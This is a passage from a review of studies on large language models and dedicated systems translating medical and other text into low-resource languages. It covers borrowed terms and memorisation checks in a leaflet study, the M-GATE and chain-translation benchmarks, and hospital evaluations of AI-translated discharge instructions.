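Untranslated English terms could also have raised the scores, because the back-translator only has to copy them. Anyaegbuna and colleagues therefore compiled 213 English medical terms from their documents and measured how many each translation kept unchanged. The share kept was 46.3% in low-resource languages and 20.5% in high-resource ones.

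Nearly all of that gap comes from Tagalog, which kept 68.2%. For the two languages to average 46.3%, Haitian Creole must have kept only about 24%. Spelling is part of the reason. Haitian Creole writes "vaccine" as *vaksen* and "cancer" as *kansè*, so an exact match with an English list finds neither, and the researchers compiled a second list of 175 French terms for that language. Exact matching also cannot distinguish a borrowed word from one that two languages happen to share, such as "virus" in English and Spanish.

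The study's argument that borrowing did not inflate the scores rests on correlations. If borrowing had inflated them, translations that kept more English should have scored higher. In the two low-resource languages combined, the rank correlation between borrowing and LaBSE was close to zero (+0.018, p = 0.82). It was negative in Haitian Creole alone (−0.380, p = 0.0003) and over all eight languages (−0.219), so borrowing went with slightly lower scores, if anything.

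The combined correlation of zero between retained English and score is less reassuring than it looks. Tagalog translations kept far more English than Haitian Creole ones and scored slightly lower on average, which lowers the combined correlation, and the negative correlation within Haitian Creole lowers it further. The most likely offset is a positive correlation within Tagalog, the language where the worry about borrowing is strongest.

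A correlation also cannot show a benefit that all translations share. If every Tagalog leaflet keeps about two thirds of its English terms, all of them may score higher as a result, with no variation in borrowing to correlate with the scores. The cancer documents also scored higher than the vaccine leaflets, so if one kind keeps more English than the other, the correlation would partly reflect the subject and not the borrowing.

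The comparison between languages best supports Anyaegbuna and colleagues on this point. The Tagalog translations kept nearly three times as many English terms as the Haitian Creole ones and still scored 0.005 lower, so any lift from borrowing must be small enough for other differences to hide it. GPT-5.1 kept 34.6% of the terms across all languages and the other models kept 23% to 27%, with no matching difference in measured quality. Borrowing may not be a fault, since medical Tagalog often uses English terms and a reader in Manila may understand "vaccine" at once. The correlations cannot show which version patients find easier to understand.

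### Had the models already seen the leaflets?

The CDC and the American Cancer Society publish these documents openly, so the models may have been trained on them. The selection rule makes this more likely, because every document had to have a professional translation in all eight languages. A model could have been trained on both an English leaflet and its Haitian Creole translation. Shao and colleagues found with their small models that a little parallel text can make a large difference to translation, and these documents come from the part of the web where Haitian Creole has such text.

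Anyaegbuna and colleagues say that the strong results in low-resource languages made them suspect memorisation. To test for it, they shuffled the sentences of ten documents and repeated the translation, reasoning that a model that had memorised a document would do worse with its sentences out of order. The score did not change significantly in 10 of 12 combinations of model and language. Both exceptions were in Tagalog. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 6.0% lower on the shuffled text (p = 0.041), while Gemini 3 Pro scored 3.0% higher (p = 0.026), although memorisation should have lowered the score.

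Two significant results out of 12 would occur by chance about 12% of the time, so they may mean nothing. But the ten non-significant results also prove little because, as Tomek and colleagues explain, ten documents are too few to detect a modest drop. Claude's drop of 6.0% is about 0.057 on the LaBSE scale, which exceeds the study's threshold for a meaningful difference. Anyaegbuna and colleagues advise caution about Claude's Tagalog scores.

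Shuffling is also a weak test in principle. It would detect a model that recites whole documents in order, but not one that remembers individual sentence pairs, because that model can produce each translation wherever the sentence appears.

Memorization could also help with back-translation. A model that has memorized the English leaflet could restore the original wording from a poor translation, and swapping in a different model would not expose this if both were trained on the CDC's website. *The Paradox of Poetic Intent in Back-Translation* reports that some models do return the original text word for word. The results for the professional translations suggest that this did not happen on a large scale here. If it had, their back-translations should also have been almost identical to the originals, but they had BLEU scores of only 43.9 to 55.8.

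The best check would be to repeat the study on documents that models are unlikely to have seen. *OpenWHO* (2025) provides 2,978 suitable documents from the World Health Organization's e-learning platform, with professional translations that web crawlers could not reach. They cover more than 20 languages, nine of them low-resource. On the low-resource test set, Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older and smaller model than those in the leaflet study, beat a large dedicated translation system from Meta by 4.79 chrF points. This result supports the general case for language models, but it does not measure the gap between high- and low-resource languages.

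### Two low-resource languages and one kind of document

Anyaegbuna and colleagues tested two low-resource languages, Tagalog and Haitian Creole, which have limited value as a guide to other low-resource languages. The study included a language only if professionals had already translated every document into it. Tagalog has 1.8 million speakers in the United States and Haitian Creole has 0.9 million, enough for health organisations to pay for translations. Most languages with as little web text have no such organisations paying for translations, and patients who speak them are the most likely to depend on machine translation.

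Two languages also give little evidence of how much low-resource languages vary. The two medium-resource languages in the study scored 0.039 apart, so a third or fourth low-resource language might well have scored far from 0.95. Haitian Creole makes up 0.003% of Common Crawl, the same share as Maltese and roughly thirty times Fijian's.

The researchers acknowledge several other limits. They tested formal patient-education material, which tends to use short declarative sentences, but not clinical notes or consent forms. They translated only from English, but doctors also need to understand what patients write. They did not distinguish Modern Standard Arabic from the dialects that most Arabic-speaking patients in the United States use, so Arabic's score, the highest in the study, may not apply to the people most likely to receive the leaflets. The results reflect the model versions of late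 2025.

Largely the same group had proposed a stricter standard a month earlier. Slator's *Why Medical AI Translation Validation Should be Different* describes their February 2026 paper, which calls for AI translations to be non-inferior to certified human ones in how well patients understand them. For example, a patient who has read discharge instructions should be able to identify what is safe to do. The paper names Haitian Creole as a language where the technology begins to fail in healthcare, and asks for independent trials before hospitals use it for that language. The leaflet study did not test patients' understanding. In it, Anyaegbuna and colleagues call for bilingual clinicians to check a random sample of the translations, and write that their data cannot justify relaxing human review of critical medical documents.

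## Benchmarks of many languages that find a steep decline

The leaflet study covered two low-resource languages and one kind of plainly written document. Two benchmarks from 2026 cover more languages and use deliberately difficult text, and on both, models lose much more meaning in low-resource languages than in high-resource ones. M-GATE (Burkert and colleagues) scores 29 languages separately, while Lost in Translation (Skorobogat and colleagues) sends each text through four languages in a row. Both use round-trip translation and share its weaknesses. Averages over dozens of models also make the decline look steeper than it is for the best models.

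### How M-GATE tests translation

Burkert and colleagues built the test from 100 English items, most of them single sentences of 6 to 20 words. Six are plain controls, and each of the other 94 contains something that translations often lose. The largest group, with 26 items, covers what a speaker implies without saying it, such as a hedged accusation, and passages where the reader has to work out which of two people did what. Other groups cover idioms, cultural allusions, nested clauses, words with several senses, and exact quantities. In one published example, fourteen claimants each receive a one-fortieth share of a settlement, and the translation must keep both numbers. The items in use are private, to keep them out of training data.

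After each round trip, three small judge models rate the English that comes back from 1 to 5, usually with the help of a note on what meaning must survive. The final score rescales the average rating to run from 0 to 1:

score = (average rating − 1) ÷ 4

A score of 0.75 therefore corresponds to an average rating of 4, the rating for translations that mostly preserve the meaning but lose some detail. A score of 0.25 corresponds to an average of 2, the rating for translations in which a substantial part of the meaning is missing or wrong.

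The main results use only 50 of the 100 items. On the full set, four strong models had average ratings between 4.33 and 4.51, too close to rank, so Burkert and colleagues kept the 50 on which those four did worst. A German score of 0.9 on these items is a strong result, and the same model would probably score higher on everyday prose.

Hard items were difficult to find. The team tried 133 new candidates, but strong models brought most of the features expected to be hard, including dates, idioms and counterfactuals, back almost intact. The most consistent failure, in languages of every resource level, was failing to preserve who did what. For example, a sentence like "she dismissed his concerns" comes back as "the concerns were dismissed", which omits who dismissed them.

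### Scores against corpus share

Burkert and colleagues tested 53 models in 82 configurations, because many models can run with different amounts of *reasoning*, the text a model writes for itself before it answers. Averaged over the whole set, Portuguese scores 0.89, German 0.88 and French 0.87, while Guarani scores 0.31, Quechua 0.30 and Fijian 0.29. The correlation between a language's score and the logarithm of its Common Crawl share is 0.86 (95% confidence interval 0.73 to 0.94).

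Because translation quality is related to the logarithm of a language's share of the archive, each tenfold cut in share lowers quality by roughly the same amount. German has about 60,000 times Fijian's share, which is nearly five tenfold steps, and scores 0.59 higher, so each step corresponds to a difference of about 0.12. By this estimate, cutting Spanish from 4.66% of the archive to 0.466% would lower its score as much as cutting Tagalog from 0.010% to 0.001%, although the Spanish cut removes more than 80 million pages and the Tagalog cut fewer than 200,000.

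Languages from the same family could make the correlation look stronger than it is, since they often have similar resources and grammar. Burkert and colleagues therefore averaged the scores within each family and recalculated the correlation, which was 0.89. The correlation is 0.86 among Indo-European languages and 0.84 among the rest.

Bias in the judges' scoring does not explain the decline either. In the sample that professional linguists also rated, the judges were 0.29 points harsher than the linguists on the best-resourced tier of languages and equally strict on the least-resourced. Human ratings would therefore widen the gap between the two tiers by about 0.07 on the 0-to-1 scale, although that sample contained far more bad translations than normal use would.

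### What the best models score

In Fijian, Mistral Small 3.2 scores 0.01 and GPT-5.4 with high reasoning scores 0.68, so an average over 82 configurations is a poor guide for someone choosing a model. The table gives four models' scores in 14 of the 29 languages, taken from Burkert and colleagues' appendix. GPT-4o, released in May 2024, is the oldest of the four.

| Language | Corpus share | GPT-4o | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.5, high reasoning |
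|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 5.98% | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Spanish | 4.66% | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Korean | 0.84% | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| Arabic | 0.65% | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Finnish | 0.37% | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Icelandic | 0.038% | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Tagalog | 0.010% | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Khmer | 0.009% | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
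| Maltese | 0.003% | 0.79 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| Kinyarwanda | 0.003% | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| Tigrinya | 0.001% | 0.05 | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.77 |
| Quechua | 0.001% | 0.07 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| Dzongkha | 0.0001% | 0.09 | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Fijian | 0.0001% | 0.36 | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.65 |

The decline is much shallower for the newest models. In a straight-line fit to each model's 29 scores, the score falls by about 0.14 for GPT-4o and about 0.04 for GPT-5.5 with every tenfold drop in corpus share. Corpus share also predicts GPT-5.5's scores less well, with a correlation of about 0.70. GPT-4o could barely translate Tigrinya or Dzongkha, and two years later the best models translate both about as well as they translate Finnish.

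Tagalog has improved more slowly. Its average score across the 82 configurations is about 0.63, and its best is 0.78, from GPT-5.5 at medium reasoning. Every configuration, including those of the smallest models, scored at least 0.79 in Spanish.

Scarce data may not be the only reason for Tagalog's low score. Tagalog uses one pronoun, *siya*, for both "he" and "she", so a model translating back into English often has to guess. Finnish and Indonesian also use one pronoun for both, and GPT-5.5 scores only 0.78 and 0.77 in them, although they have 37 and 110 times Tagalog's share of Common Crawl. Icelandic, which distinguishes "he" from "she" and has a tenth of Finnish's share, scores 0.92. Languages without this distinction would be expected to score lower on a test full of items about who did what. This is only a plausible reading of the scores, but if it is right, Finnish is a fairer comparison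 for Tagalog than Spanish is, and Tagalog's gap for GPT-5.5 shrinks from 0.14 to 0.05.

Round-trip scores also don't test the grammar of the intermediate text, so M-GATE has a second task in which models judge whether sentences in each language are grammatical. Linguists wrote the sentences, aiming for at least 150 per language, and Burkert and colleagues kept 100 of those that passed a cross-check, mainly those that the most models misjudged. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the best models reach 0.36, and 29 of the 53 score at or below chance. A sample of the models scored between 0.68 and 0.94 on ordinary errors not selected for difficulty. A model can therefore proofread for common mistakes but will miss many subtle ones. The sentences differ between languages, so these scores cannot show whether grammar gets worse as resources fall.

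### Chains of four languages

Skorobogat and colleagues collected 200 English texts, mostly paragraphs. A fifth are academic abstracts, a fifth are informal, with slang and idioms, and the rest test implied meaning, politeness and the links between sentences. Each text goes through eight separate chains of four languages, and each chain ends with a translation back into English. A judge model, Grok 4.1 Fast, deducts points for errors under the MQM scheme, and a text passes if it scores at least 80 out of 100.

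Skorobogat and colleagues assign resource labels to whole chains of languages. They call a chain high-resource if all four of its languages are well-resourced, but they set no numerical cut-off. Tagalog, which is low-resource in M-GATE and the leaflet study, is the last language in a chain they call medium-resource. The table shows the share of texts that passed.

| Level | Chains | Gemini 3 Flash | Gemma 4 31B | Kimi K2 Thinking |
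|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Japanese, Korean, Chinese, Russian; Romanian, Hungarian, German, Polish; Bulgarian, Greek, Turkish, Persian | 97.0% | 89.0% | 84.0% |
| Medium | Icelandic, Swedish, Finnish, Lithuanian; Chinese, Thai, Vietnamese, Tagalog; Hindi, Tamil, Bengali, Punjabi | 94.7% | 81.3% | 65.0% |
| Low | Swahili, Arabic, Hausa, Amharic; Portuguese, Quechua, Spanish, Guarani | 59.2% | 32.0% | 2.8% |

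Gemini 3 Flash was far ahead of the other 21 configurations on the low-resource chains. Gemma 4 31B came second with 32.0%, the best result among models with downloadable weights. But Gemini was the only closed model in the test, and in M-GATE several OpenAI and Anthropic models beat it on low-resource languages.

A chain exaggerates small differences in quality because every text goes through five translations, and a later step can't restore what an earlier one dropped. Suppose that each step leaves a text good enough with probability p, regardless of what happened at the other steps. Then the share of texts that pass the whole chain is:

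pass rate = p⁵

If a text has a 0.99 probability of passing each step, 95% of texts pass the whole chain. At 0.90, only 59% do, and at 0.80, 33%. By the same calculation, Gemini's 97.0% on high-resource chains corresponds to a failure rate of about 0.6% per step, and its 59.2% on low-resource chains to about 10% per step. A 10% failure rate is still serious, but it is much lower than the two in five that the low-resource score might suggest for a single translation.

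Errors that are harmless on their own can also add up. A major error takes 5 points off the score, so if a model makes one at every step, the text passes with 90 after the two steps of an ordinary round trip but fails with 75 after a five-step chain.

The formula assumes that all steps are equally hard, but they aren't. In the South American chain, every step except English to Portuguese, four of the five, goes into or out of Quechua or Guarani. Gemini passed 40.0% of texts on that chain and 78.5% on the African one, while Gemma passed 4.0% and 60.0%. Skorobogat and colleagues concede that a chain obscures how well a model handles any single language.

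Chain length alone cannot explain the steep decline, because the high-resource chains are just as long. Results from M-GATE, which tests one language at a time, also suggest that the languages themselves contribute. In Burkert and colleagues' test, Gemini 3 Flash with minimal reasoning scored 0.89 in Spanish, 0.47 in Quechua and 0.40 in Guarani.

Pass rates also varied by type of text, averaging 61.5% across models and chains for texts that test basic meaning and 30.8% for informal ones. A health leaflet is closer to the texts that test basic meaning, while a patient's text message is closer to the informal ones.

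### How fast the gap is closing

Burkert and colleagues plotted each model's score in its best configuration against the model's release date, for models released between May 2024 and June 2026. They class ten languages as low-resource, judging that these have little presence in models' training data. Along the fitted trend, the average for these languages rose from 0.33 to 0.51, while the average for high-resource languages rose from 0.82 to 0.85. Part of the narrowing of this gap is inevitable because high-resource scores have little room left to rise. The best recent models reach about 0.74 on the low-resource languages.

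The trend is based on different models from many companies, and a newer model is not always better. OpenAI's average scores for each tier, listed in order of model release, show this.

| Model | High-resource | Medium-resource | Low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.38 |
| GPT-5, with reasoning | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.66 |
| GPT-5.1, no reasoning | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.38 |
| GPT-5.5, no reasoning | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.63 |
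| GPT-5.5, high reasoning | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.74 |

GPT-5.1 did no better on low-resource languages than GPT-4o about a year and a half earlier, and much worse than GPT-5. Reasoning seems to account for a good part of the difference. It raised GPT-5.5's average by 0.11 on low-resource languages and by only 0.03 on high-resource ones. Across all models, reasoning improved translation in each of the 27 comparisons that Burkert and colleagues made.

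Skorobogat and colleagues, however, found that reasoning raised DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp's pass rate on low-resource chains from 1.0% to 7.2% but lowered Gemma 4 31B's from 32.0% to 27.2%. It also often made translations of informal text worse. They suggest that reasoning can prevent some severe errors in an unfamiliar language but cannot supply words the model never learned.

Closing the gap this way also costs money, because users pay for the tokens a model writes while reasoning. Some scripts also need many more tokens than others. Compared with English, each character of Khmer takes about 2.2 times as many tokens with Google's tokenizer, and the same workload can cost about six times as much with another company's. In M-GATE, configurations that cost more to run tended to translate better (rank correlation 0.71). A clinic that serves Khmer speakers on a small budget is therefore likely to get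 worse translations than the table's best column shows.

### Newer models on easier sentences

M-GATE's paper covers models released up to June 2026. *Hy-MT3* (2026), a November report by Tencent's Hunyuan team on its new translation models, includes GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. The team used FLORES-200, a public set of professionally translated sentences in 200 languages, to compare 33 widely used languages with 64 others that they call lower-resource, again without a numerical cut-off. Two language models checked each translation against the professional one, listed its errors and gave it a score from 0 to 100. The scores below combine translation into and out of English.

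| System | 33 languages | 64 lower-resource languages |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 95.1 | 95.1 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 95.2 | 93.8 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 94.6 | 94.1 |
| Hy-MT3, 30 billion parameters | 94.8 | 92.7 |
| Microsoft Translator | 89.1 | 79.4 |
| Hy-MT2, 30 billion parameters | 92.1 | 67.8 |
| Tower-Plus, 72 billion parameters | 80.3 | 55.8 |

The three frontier models lost almost nothing on the lower-resource languages. Their losses were still small, between 2.4 and 3.7 points, under a second scoring method that used a different judge model. Taken at face value, these results mean that the steep decline has nearly disappeared for frontier models translating ordinary sentences.

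This result calls for some caution. FLORES-200 has been public since 2022, so models may have trained on its sentences and reference translations, whereas M-GATE's items are private. One of the two judges, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, was also one of the models tested, and with reasoning switched on it received the highest score. Combining both directions also hides performance in the harder one, since general models usually translate from a low-resource language better than into it.

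The judges may not be proficient enough in the smaller languages. In Tencent's test of translation between Mandarin and five minority languages or varieties, including Tibetan and Uyghur, the two scoring methods gave GPT-6.1 Sol 92.1 and 71.8. On the 33 widely used languages, they differed by only about three points. GPT-OSS-120B, the judge that gave the lower score, scored 0.03 on Dzongkha, a close relative of Tibetan, in M-GATE.

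Tencent checked its scoring method against human judgment by having ten annotators rate 651 translations, all between Chinese and English. It also tested the method on ratings from the 2026 Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), where it agreed with human raters better than COMET or chrF did. That test covered only eight translation directions and used a different judge model from the two used for the table.

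On the same conference's translation test, which uses harder text than FLORES-200, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 89.5, Claude Opus 5.5 89.2 and Gemini 4 Argon 87.1. Tencent left out three language pairs, from English into Ligurian, Ladin and Northern Sami. These are small European languages, the kind most likely to show a decline, so the 20 remaining pairs do not establish how well current models translate the lowest-resource languages.

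### Dedicated translation systems

The table also shows that a dedicated translation system can match a general model only in languages its developers trained it on. Tencent's previous model, Hy-MT2, covered 38 languages and scored 67.8 on the 64 lower-resource languages. *Hy-MT3* covers 102 languages, and its model of the same size scored 92.7. That model activates only 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters for each token, so it needs far less computing power than the general models it competes with. Tower-Plus has more than twice as many parameters, but it was built for 27 languages and did much worse in other languages.

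In earlier comparisons, Gemini 2.5 Flash beat Meta's older 200-language system on the low-resource languages of OpenWHO, but the specialised models of Alastruey and colleagues, which cover far more languages, matched or beat a much larger general model. Whether the developers gathered enough data in a language therefore matters more than whether the model is specialised or general.

Some reported wins over general models are weak evidence of translation quality. In *Reference-Free Post-Training of Open Large Language Models for Multilingual Machine Translation*, Han, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained a 12-billion-parameter model for 46 languages. It scored higher than Google Translate, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 on two learned metrics, XCOMET and COMETKiwi, but its training reward was the average of those two metrics. Training with this reward raised both metrics by more than a point but lowered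 BLEU by 1.2, and the final model scores below Google Translate and Gemini 3 Pro on BLEU.

These metrics can give a high score to a fluent translation in the wrong language, so during training Han and colleagues set the reward to zero whenever a language detector found that the output was not in the requested language. Anyone who scores a low-resource language with such a metric needs the same check, and a detector that is reliable for that language.

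### Why the leaflet study found no gap

M-GATE also covers two of the leaflet study's four models, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, and five of the study's eight languages, so the results can be compared fairly directly. The LaBSE column gives the leaflet study's averages over its four models, and the other columns give the scores that Burkert and colleagues report for runs without extended reasoning.

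| Language | Leaflets: LaBSE | M-GATE: GPT-5.1 | M-GATE: Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 0.976 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Spanish | 0.954 | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| Tagalog | 0.950 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Chinese | 0.942 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| Korean | 0.937 | 0.80 | 0.81 |

Tagalog scores level with Spanish on leaflets but about 0.25 lower on M-GATE, with the same models. The choice of languages therefore cannot fully explain the conflicting results, and the sentences and scoring must account for much of the conflict. Reasoning raised Claude Opus 4.5's M-GATE scores to 0.91 in Spanish and 0.67 in Tagalog, but the gap remained.

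The choice of score greatly affects how much a single error lowers the average. If a model reverses one instruction in a leaflet of 20 sentences, the leaflet's average LaBSE score would fall by about 0.001, assuming the results for Greek carry over. M-GATE's judges would give that sentence a 1 instead of a 5, which would lower the average by 0.05 on a 0–1 scale, about fifty times as much. Anyaegbuna and colleagues could have missed a real difference in Tagalog because their main score hardly changes when a sentence is mistranslated.

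M-GATE's Tagalog score probably overstates how badly models would translate a vaccine leaflet. The hard half of M-GATE consists of text that strong models still get wrong, and most of the benchmark's irony and hedging has no counterpart in a leaflet, which repeats a small set of terms and rarely depends on irony or allusion. Some of the same difficulties do occur in medicine. A leaflet for the mother of a newborn boy might include the sentence "If she has a fever, he may need a test". Tagalog *siya* means both "he" and "she", so a translation that uses it for both people leaves the reader to guess who has the fever and who needs the test. A good translator would write "the mother" and "the baby".

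Even simple sentences are translated less well in some languages. M-GATE's control items, such as a sentence about children playing in a yard until dinner, average only 0.79 across all models. High-resource languages generally score above that even on the hard items, so much of the loss on the control items must come from lower-resource languages.

The leaflet study also had no languages from the very bottom of the range. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.61 in Tagalog but 0.29 in Fijian and 0.28 in Guarani, where most of the meaning was lost. Haitian Creole is not in M-GATE, and its corpus share of 0.003% does not show where it would fall, because GPT-5.1 scored 0.79 in Maltese and 0.48 in Kinyarwanda, which both have that same share.

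The results are therefore consistent. Strong models translate simple, public, formal text into a language like Tagalog with little loss of overall meaning, and the Tencent results suggest that newer ones do so for dozens of other languages. Quality declines when the text is hard, the model is weak or small, or the language has very little data. It is unclear how much of this decline would remain in real medical documents, because LaBSE is not sensitive enough to detect it and M-GATE contains no such documents. Scoring the leaflets sentence by sentence with M-GATE's judges would be an easy next step.

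## Human judgments of hospital translations and the rule on human review

Neither the leaflet study nor M-GATE had Tagalog readers check whether Tagalog translations were right. Hospital researchers have done this kind of check in a range of languages, mostly on discharge instructions, the written advice patients take home about medicines, warning signs and follow-up visits.

In 2024, a team led by Ryan Brewster of Boston Children's Hospital compared ChatGPT and Google Translate with professional translators on standardised discharge instructions for children. Both programs did about as well as the professionals in Spanish and Portuguese. They did worse in Haitian Creole, where the team had safety concerns, according to a later paper by Brewster, Tse and colleagues (2025), *Evaluating human-in-the-loop strategies for artificial intelligence-enabled translation*.

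That ranking is consistent with quality falling as resources fall, but an older test fits the pattern less well. In *A Pragmatic Assessment of Google Translate for Emergency Department Instructions*, Taira, Kreger and colleagues (2021) asked native speakers of seven languages to rate Google's translations of 20 common phrases. Wu, Mackey and colleagues (2026), in *Assessment of Artificial Intelligence-based Translation Tools for Emergency Department Discharge Instructions*, give the accuracy rates as 94% for Spanish, 90% for Tagalog, 82.5% for Korean, 81.7% for Chinese, 77.5% for Vietnamese, 67.5% for Farsi and 55% for Armenian. Tagalog scored higher than Chinese, although Chinese has hundreds of times Tagalog's share of Common Crawl. However, the difference is fewer than two phrases in 20, and the raters were volunteers.

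### Real discharge instructions in four languages

*Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence vs Professionally Translated Discharge Instructions*, by Melissa Martos and colleagues, reports a larger comparison. It used 34 sets of instructions that Seattle Children's Hospital had given to families, divided into 148 sections of about 30 to 80 words. An AI system and professional translators each translated every section into Spanish, Simplified Chinese, Vietnamese and Somali.

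The AI system was Azure AI Translator, Microsoft's dedicated translation system, not a language model. The hospital had tried a language model on two instructions per language, but its language staff preferred the dedicated system and its informatics leaders worried that a language model would invent content. The researchers also trained Azure on the hospital's own professional translations (1,917 in Spanish, 433 in Vietnamese and 216 in Chinese). In blinded comparisons, bilingual staff saw an improvement only in Vietnamese. Microsoft did not offer this training for Somali.

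Two other professional translators per language then scored each section from 1 to 5 for fluency, adequacy, meaning and severity of errors, without knowing whether a person or a machine had translated it. The researchers counted severity scores of 1 (the error harms the patient), 2 (it impairs care) and 3 (it delays care) as clinically important.

| Language | Meaning score, AI | Meaning score, professional | Sections with a clinically important error, AI | Sections with a clinically important error, professional |
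|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 4.46 | 4.54 | 7% | 7% |
| Vietnamese | 3.45 | 4.03 | 41% | 14% |
| Simplified Chinese | 3.31 | 4.26 | 52% | 20% |
| Somali | 2.31 | 4.28 | 92% | 13% |

The researchers decided in advance to count the AI as non-inferior if they could rule out a shortfall of 0.2 points or more. In Spanish, the AI met this standard on adequacy and severity. It narrowly missed on meaning, where the confidence interval reached exactly 0.20, and it was clearly less fluent. In the other three languages, it was worse on all four scales.

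Resource level did not predict this result. Spanish, Chinese and Vietnamese are all high-resource by corpus share, and Chinese has a larger share than Spanish. Yet more than seven times as many sections had clinically important errors in Chinese as in Spanish. A hospital that approved the tool for every high-resource language would have approved it for two languages in which about half the sections contained such an error. Somali, which Brewster and colleagues class as digitally underrepresented, came last, so a shortage of data probably still matters.

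Some of the difference between languages could come from stricter raters, since the Chinese raters also found more errors in the professional translations. Subtracting the professionals' error rate from the AI's removes part of that effect. The result is zero in Spanish, 27 percentage points in Vietnamese, 32 in Chinese and 79 in Somali, so the order of the languages doesn't change.

Families read the whole instruction sheet, so the error rate per sheet matters. At least one clinically important error appeared in 24% of the AI's Spanish sheets (12% of the professionals'), 82% of its Vietnamese sheets (38%), 88% of its Chinese sheets (59%) and 97% of its Somali sheets (32%). The Spanish difference, eight sheets against four, was not statistically significant, but 34 sheets are too few to rule out a real doubling of the risk. The professionals' errors also mean that human translation is not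 an error-free standard.

### Correcting GPT-4o's drafts

In December 2024, Brewster and colleagues tested the language model GPT-4o on 20 free-text instructions from real hospital stays, averaging 75 words each. They compared three versions in each of six languages: an unedited GPT-4o translation, a GPT-4o draft corrected by a professional linguist, and a professional translation from scratch. Twelve linguists, 16 clinicians and 14 family caregivers scored each version from 1 to 5 without knowing its origin and named the one they preferred.

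| Language | GPT-4o alone, rated against professionals | Minutes to correct a draft | Minutes to translate from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | Similar | 9.0 | 16.5 |
| Bengali | Similar | 7.5 | 13.5 |
| Simplified Chinese | Lower | 7.4 | 18.8 |
| Arabic | Lower | 3.5 | 18.0 |
| Somali | Lowest | 3.9 | 21.0 |
| Armenian | Lowest | 11.2 | 13.0 |

Ranking languages by corpus share again gives the wrong order. GPT-4o matched the professionals in Bengali, which was narrowly low-resource with 0.093% of Common Crawl in 2023, but not in Chinese. Part of the explanation may be that the professionals' Bengali translations were easier to match, since raters gave them an average of only 3.5 for overall quality, against 3.6 for GPT-4o.

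Correcting GPT-4o's drafts removed most of their deficit in quality. In Armenian, the average rating for overall quality was 2.4 for GPT-4o alone, 3.9 for the corrected drafts and 3.6 for professional translations. Across all languages, raters preferred the corrected version 46.5% of the time and the professional one 28.4% of the time. Correcting a draft took 7.1 minutes on average, compared with 16.8 for a new translation.

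The Somali results are less reassuring. GPT-4o's Somali translations were among its worst, yet the linguist spent under four minutes on each draft, less than half the time spent on the much better Spanish drafts. The corrected Somali texts still scored below the professional ones for adequacy and fluency, and raters preferred the professional ones slightly more often. The linguist may have accepted too much of the machine's wording. Brewster and colleagues name over-reliance on automated output as a risk of this way of working, but linguists may also differ in speed.

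The study is also limited because it reports ratings and preferences but no rate of clinically important errors, so its results cannot be compared directly with the Seattle results. Another limit is that the raters agreed with each other only moderately in every language except Armenian.

Professional translators already routinely correct machine drafts. For *Comparing Large Language Models and Traditional Machine Translation Tools*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ordered certified translations of two medical summaries to use as references. The provider told them that people had produced the Chinese and Vietnamese versions from scratch, but that the Arabic one had started as an AI draft. A study that scores AI against a professional reference may therefore be partly comparing it with other AI output.

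### Studies published in 2026

In two 2026 papers, professionals rated language models' translations. Carreras Tartak, Brewster and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Spanish Translations of Emergency Department Discharge Instructions*, tested Claude Sonnet 3.5 on 100 real instructions from a Boston emergency department. Two Spanish-speaking physicians and two certified medical interpreters scored the translations on five scales, and the averages ranged from 4.8 to 5.0 out of 5. A score of 3 or lower meant a translation was unfit for clinical use. Reviewers gave such a score only once, when one objected to *conmoción cerebral* for "concussion". The team judged the term acceptable because Spanish speakers use it alongside *concusión*.

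Finding no unacceptable translation in 100 is good evidence, but the true rate could still be up to about 3%. The researchers did not compare the translations with professional ones. Their result is consistent with a 2025 study by Ray and colleagues, described by Briva-Iglesias, in which GPT-4o's Spanish translations of personalised instructions for children were comparable to professional translations.

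Wu and colleagues compared ChatGPT-4, Microsoft Copilot and Google Translate in Albanian, Brazilian Portuguese and Vietnamese. One professional medical translator per language rated four short instructions that emergency physicians had written for the study. The average scores were 3.79, 3.60 and 3.50 out of 5. Copilot and Google Translate both made potentially harmful errors, such as mistranslated abbreviations, in Albanian and Portuguese. ChatGPT-4 made none, but it produced only 12 translations, so its true rate of potentially harmful ones could be as high as 22%.

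In Wu and colleagues' study, no tool made a potentially harmful error in Vietnamese. This result isn't directly comparable with the 41% in Seattle, because the Seattle rate includes errors that only delay care. That rate also comes from a different system and from real hospital documents of up to 1,177 words, while Wu and colleagues' texts had at most 109.

The language models in all these studies date from 2024. On M-GATE's low-resource languages, GPT-5.5 scored about twice as high as GPT-4o, so the human ratings probably understate what current models can do in languages like Somali. How much they understate it for discharge instructions is unknown. The leaflet study tested newer models on medical text, but scored the translations automatically.

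### The errors themselves

*Viability of Machine Translation for Healthcare in Low-Resourced Languages* (Nigatu, Mehandru and colleagues, 2025) provides the most detailed collection of medical translation errors in low-resource languages. It examines Google Translate's Amharic and Tigrinya, using 250 sentences from World Health Organization information pages and 250 from American discharge summaries for each language. Native speakers rated whether each translation kept the meaning and how dangerous any error was, and a physician who speaks both languages checked the ratings.

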